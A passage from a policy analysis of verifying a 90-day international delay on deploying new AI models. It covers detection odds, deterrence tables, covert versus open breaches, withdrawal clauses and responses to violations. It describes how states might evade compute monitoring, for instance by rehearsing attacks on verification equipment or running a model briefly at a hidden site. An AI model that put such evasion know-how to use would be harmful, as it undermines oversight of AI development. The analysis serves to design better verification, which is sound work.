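The rival was also lucky to hear of the breach by day 40. If its outside sources have a combined 30% chance of finding a hidden site in 90 days, they have only a 13% chance of finding it in 35. If the unit had run its copy on declared chips behind network taps, daily re-runs would probably have caught it within 15 days. The rival could then have checked stored records instead of an engineer's story.

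Stationing inspectors in the country and agreeing on a response in advance might save two weeks, but it would also leave less time to check whether the engineer was lying.

### Whether cheating pays

If the response comes too late to stop the cheater from gaining, the agreement has to rely on deterrence, so the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught must exceed the gain. Suppose the cheater's government values early use at 10 and measures losses on the same scale. The table shows the expected loss from getting caught, and cheating is worthwhile wherever this is below 10.

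| Chance of detection | Getting caught costs 20 | Costs 40 | Costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (one copy on declared chips for a day) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 30% (a hidden site for the whole wait) | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 99% (one copy on declared chips for the whole wait) | 20 | 40 | 99 |

With a 5% chance of detection, a loss from being caught of ten times the gain would not deter a breach, while with a 30% chance the loss would have to be more than 33 to outweigh a gain of 10. A laboratory would gain less from one day than from the whole wait, so the first row overstates its incentive to breach, but a team that could find a valuable flaw in a day might still gain the full 10.

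These figures assume that the rival responds to every breach it finds. If it responds to only half of them, a 30% chance of detection gives only a 15% chance of a response. The expected cost in the middle column then falls from 12 to 6, which is less than the gain from cheating.

Deterrence also depends on whether the response takes back what the cheater gained. In Gan's main example, each state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. A cheater whose rival responds in time ends up in the race, so it risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, and a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it could keep the 0.7 after discovery, as a unit with a new software flaw could, the chance would have to be 47%. Gan chose these values for illustration. A 32% chance of detection also deters only a government that weighs gains and losses this way, and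 one that cheats regardless has a 68% chance of success.

### Cheaters who want to stay hidden

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) gave cryptographers a formal definition of a covert adversary, one who is willing to break any rule but does not want to get caught. Most earlier work had assumed either participants who follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, or malicious ones who will do anything. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert adversary was realistic for many political and diplomatic settings.

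Protecting against such a cheater takes much less computation. In the basic method, one party sends two scrambled versions of a calculation, and the other party opens one at random to check it. This gives at least a 50% chance of catching an attempt to cheat, and using ten versions raises this minimum to 90%.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* distinguishes between open and covert attacks on the equipment that monitors data centres. An openly hostile state can attack the equipment as often as it likes, but a state cheating covertly has to avoid detection every time. However, the covert state can build a replica of the equipment at home and practise until its method works reliably.

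Aumann and Lindell measure the chance of detection for each attempt to cheat. A player who cheats in one game out of a hundred can be caught in at most one game out of a hundred, however good the checks. Similarly, if a state cheated only on its most valuable model, nearly all its records would look honest. Their method also never accuses an honest player, whereas arms inspectors cannot promise to avoid false accusations.

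A state may stop hiding when secrecy costs it too much. Hidden use has to be small, while open use could involve thousands of copies. Let *p* and *L* again be the chance of detection and the cost of getting caught, and *g*ₛ and *g*ₒ the gains from secret and open use. Secret cheating is worth *g*ₛ − *pL* and open cheating *g*ₒ − *L*, so a state that has decided to cheat will do it openly if

*g*ₒ − *g*ₛ > (1 − *p*)*L*

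If *L* is 40, open use has to be worth 28 more than secret use for a cheater to choose it when *p* is 30%, but only 0.4 more when *p* is 99%. Good monitoring can therefore lead a determined cheater to breach openly. This still leaves the rival better off, because it can respond without first detecting and attributing the breach.

A government is most likely to cheat openly in a crisis, when it cares little about future cooperation. The Soviet Union, for example, openly resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

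### Day 91, extensions and withdrawal

The owner may use the delay to prepare for mass use on day 91. It can rent chips, install thousands of copies of the model and train staff, as long as the copies do no real work. To an outside observer, these preparations look much like the start of a breach.

Breaches in the last weeks of the wait are also hard to answer. If a breach begins on day 75 and takes 35 days to detect, the rival learns of it on day 110, when the wait is over and using the model is legal. The agreement would therefore have to let inquiries continue after the wait, require operators to keep their records, and apply penalties to the next model.

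The parties could instead extend the wait during an investigation, but if suspicion alone were enough, a rival could delay every good model. To limit this, the parties could allow only one extension of 14 days, and only when two sources agree. Even then, the extension would mainly affect the owner's customers, because a unit that has ignored the 90-day wait will also ignore the extra 14 days.

A dissatisfied state may also leave the agreement. Finke surveyed exit clauses in arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly specify how a member can leave, rather than what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose. Several arms treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The required notice is three months in New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, six months in the 1991 START treaty, and a year in the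 Paris climate agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, which Japan gave in 1934.

Members can disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members don't recognise it. Leaving out an exit clause would not settle whether members can withdraw, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties they still may if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

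For an agreement that caps the computing used in training, Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for the largest permitted training run and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so if members gave notice when building began, they would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements, but it would be too long if construction became faster. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

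The four-month notice period is longer than the 90-day wait because it allows time for building a data centre, while the wait allows time for testing one model. The longer notice is useful for a deployment delay. With only 30 days' notice, a state could register a model and give notice on 1 March, then start using the model on 31 March. With four months' notice, it would remain bound until 1 July, a month after the model's wait ended. The state could still avoid most of the wait for a model registered on 1 June, unless waits already under way continued after it ceased to be bound.

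But four months is far too long to wait to respond to a breach, so the injured state would need a separate right to suspend its own obligations at once.

### What the injured state could do

The possible responses differ in speed and in the harm they would do if the accused state were innocent.

| Response | How soon it could take effect | Effect on a cheater | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
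| Questions in a joint commission | Days | None directly, but they help establish the facts | Little harm |
| Matching use of the injured state's own waiting model | Hours or days | Cancels some of the remaining advantage | Breaks the agreement for no reason |
| Suspending the rule for later models | At the next registration | Ends the rival's restraint | Both lose the delay until they restore it |
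| Economic sanctions | Months | Depends on the cheater and on allies | Damages trade and trust |
| Limits on chip supply | Months or years | Slows future models | The same, and the rival makes more of its own chips |

A joint commission is the natural first place to take a complaint, as it was for the Americans and Soviets under SALT I. It would have to exist before the first dispute, because a 90-day calendar leaves no time to negotiate who attends. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A commission could grow out of that work.

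Matching the cheater's use of a model is the quickest way to limit its lead, but the threat to do so may not be believable. In Gan's main example, an injured state that restarts recovers 1.2 in strategic value and takes on 0.8 in extra cost and risk, so it would restart. In a version with much higher risks, where an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting, and its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. A government that agreed to a delay because it feared untested models would have a similar problem, since its fastest response would be to use one.

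Suspension for later models is slower, but the deterrence calculation relies on that loss. Sanctions would probably take longer to work than the agreed delay lasts, though they can be effective. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with an important part in North Korea's decisions during the nuclear crisis of the early 1990s.

AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused or revoked inspectors' access, the other could slow that country's AI development through export controls or by sabotaging key chip suppliers. Neither measure would stop a unit that already had its two servers, and if the alarm were false, sabotage would be an attack on a country that had kept its promise. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so easing those limits in stages while China complies might work better than threatening new ones.

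American accusations have failed to convince allies before. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that many friendly governments concluded they could not trust American evidence. Some may also have found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the accused.

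Suppose that wrongly ending the agreement would do the injured state twice as much harm as leaving a real breach unanswered. It should end the agreement only if it thinks the chance that the other state broke it is above two-thirds. One report of the kind described earlier raises that chance to about 40%, which justifies questions and an inspection. A second, independent report raises it to about 80%, which justifies suspension. Gan's model avoids this uncertainty by assuming that every finding is true and public.

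### Whether 90 days is too short to police

A sceptic could argue that a 90-day wait gives inspectors too little time. Even with a lucky tip, the rival in the example responded only after 70% of the unit's early use was over.

A longer delay would give inspectors more time but would also increase what a cheater could gain. If outside sources have a 30% chance of finding a hidden site in 90 days, then at the same rate they have a 66% chance in 270 days. If the penalty for getting caught stays at 40, the expected penalty rises from 12 to 26. But if the gain from early use grows in proportion to the delay, it rises from 10 to 30. The expected penalty would therefore exceed the gain, and deter cheating, only under the shorter delay.

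Repeated waits give a rival more chances to find a breach than a single wait does. Suppose a state registers a new model every three months and uses each one early at the same hidden site. After four waits, the chance that the rival has found the site is 76%. A later tip can also lead inspectors to check stored records from earlier waits. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier because each side has more future benefits to lose, though the model does not include this effect.

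False alarms also build up over successive waits. If each of four sources independently has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach during a wait, an honest state has a 56% chance of at least one false report over four waits. Over the same period, the chance that two or more sources wrongly report a breach during the same wait is about 5%, so the record is useful only if the parties treat a single report as a reason to ask questions.

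The record works best against a laboratory that wants a lasting research advantage, because it would have to cheat on model after model. The hardest violator to catch would be an intelligence service that uses one model for six weeks, finds the flaw it wanted and shuts down the servers. Even perfect inspections of every later model would find nothing, because the state would be complying by then.
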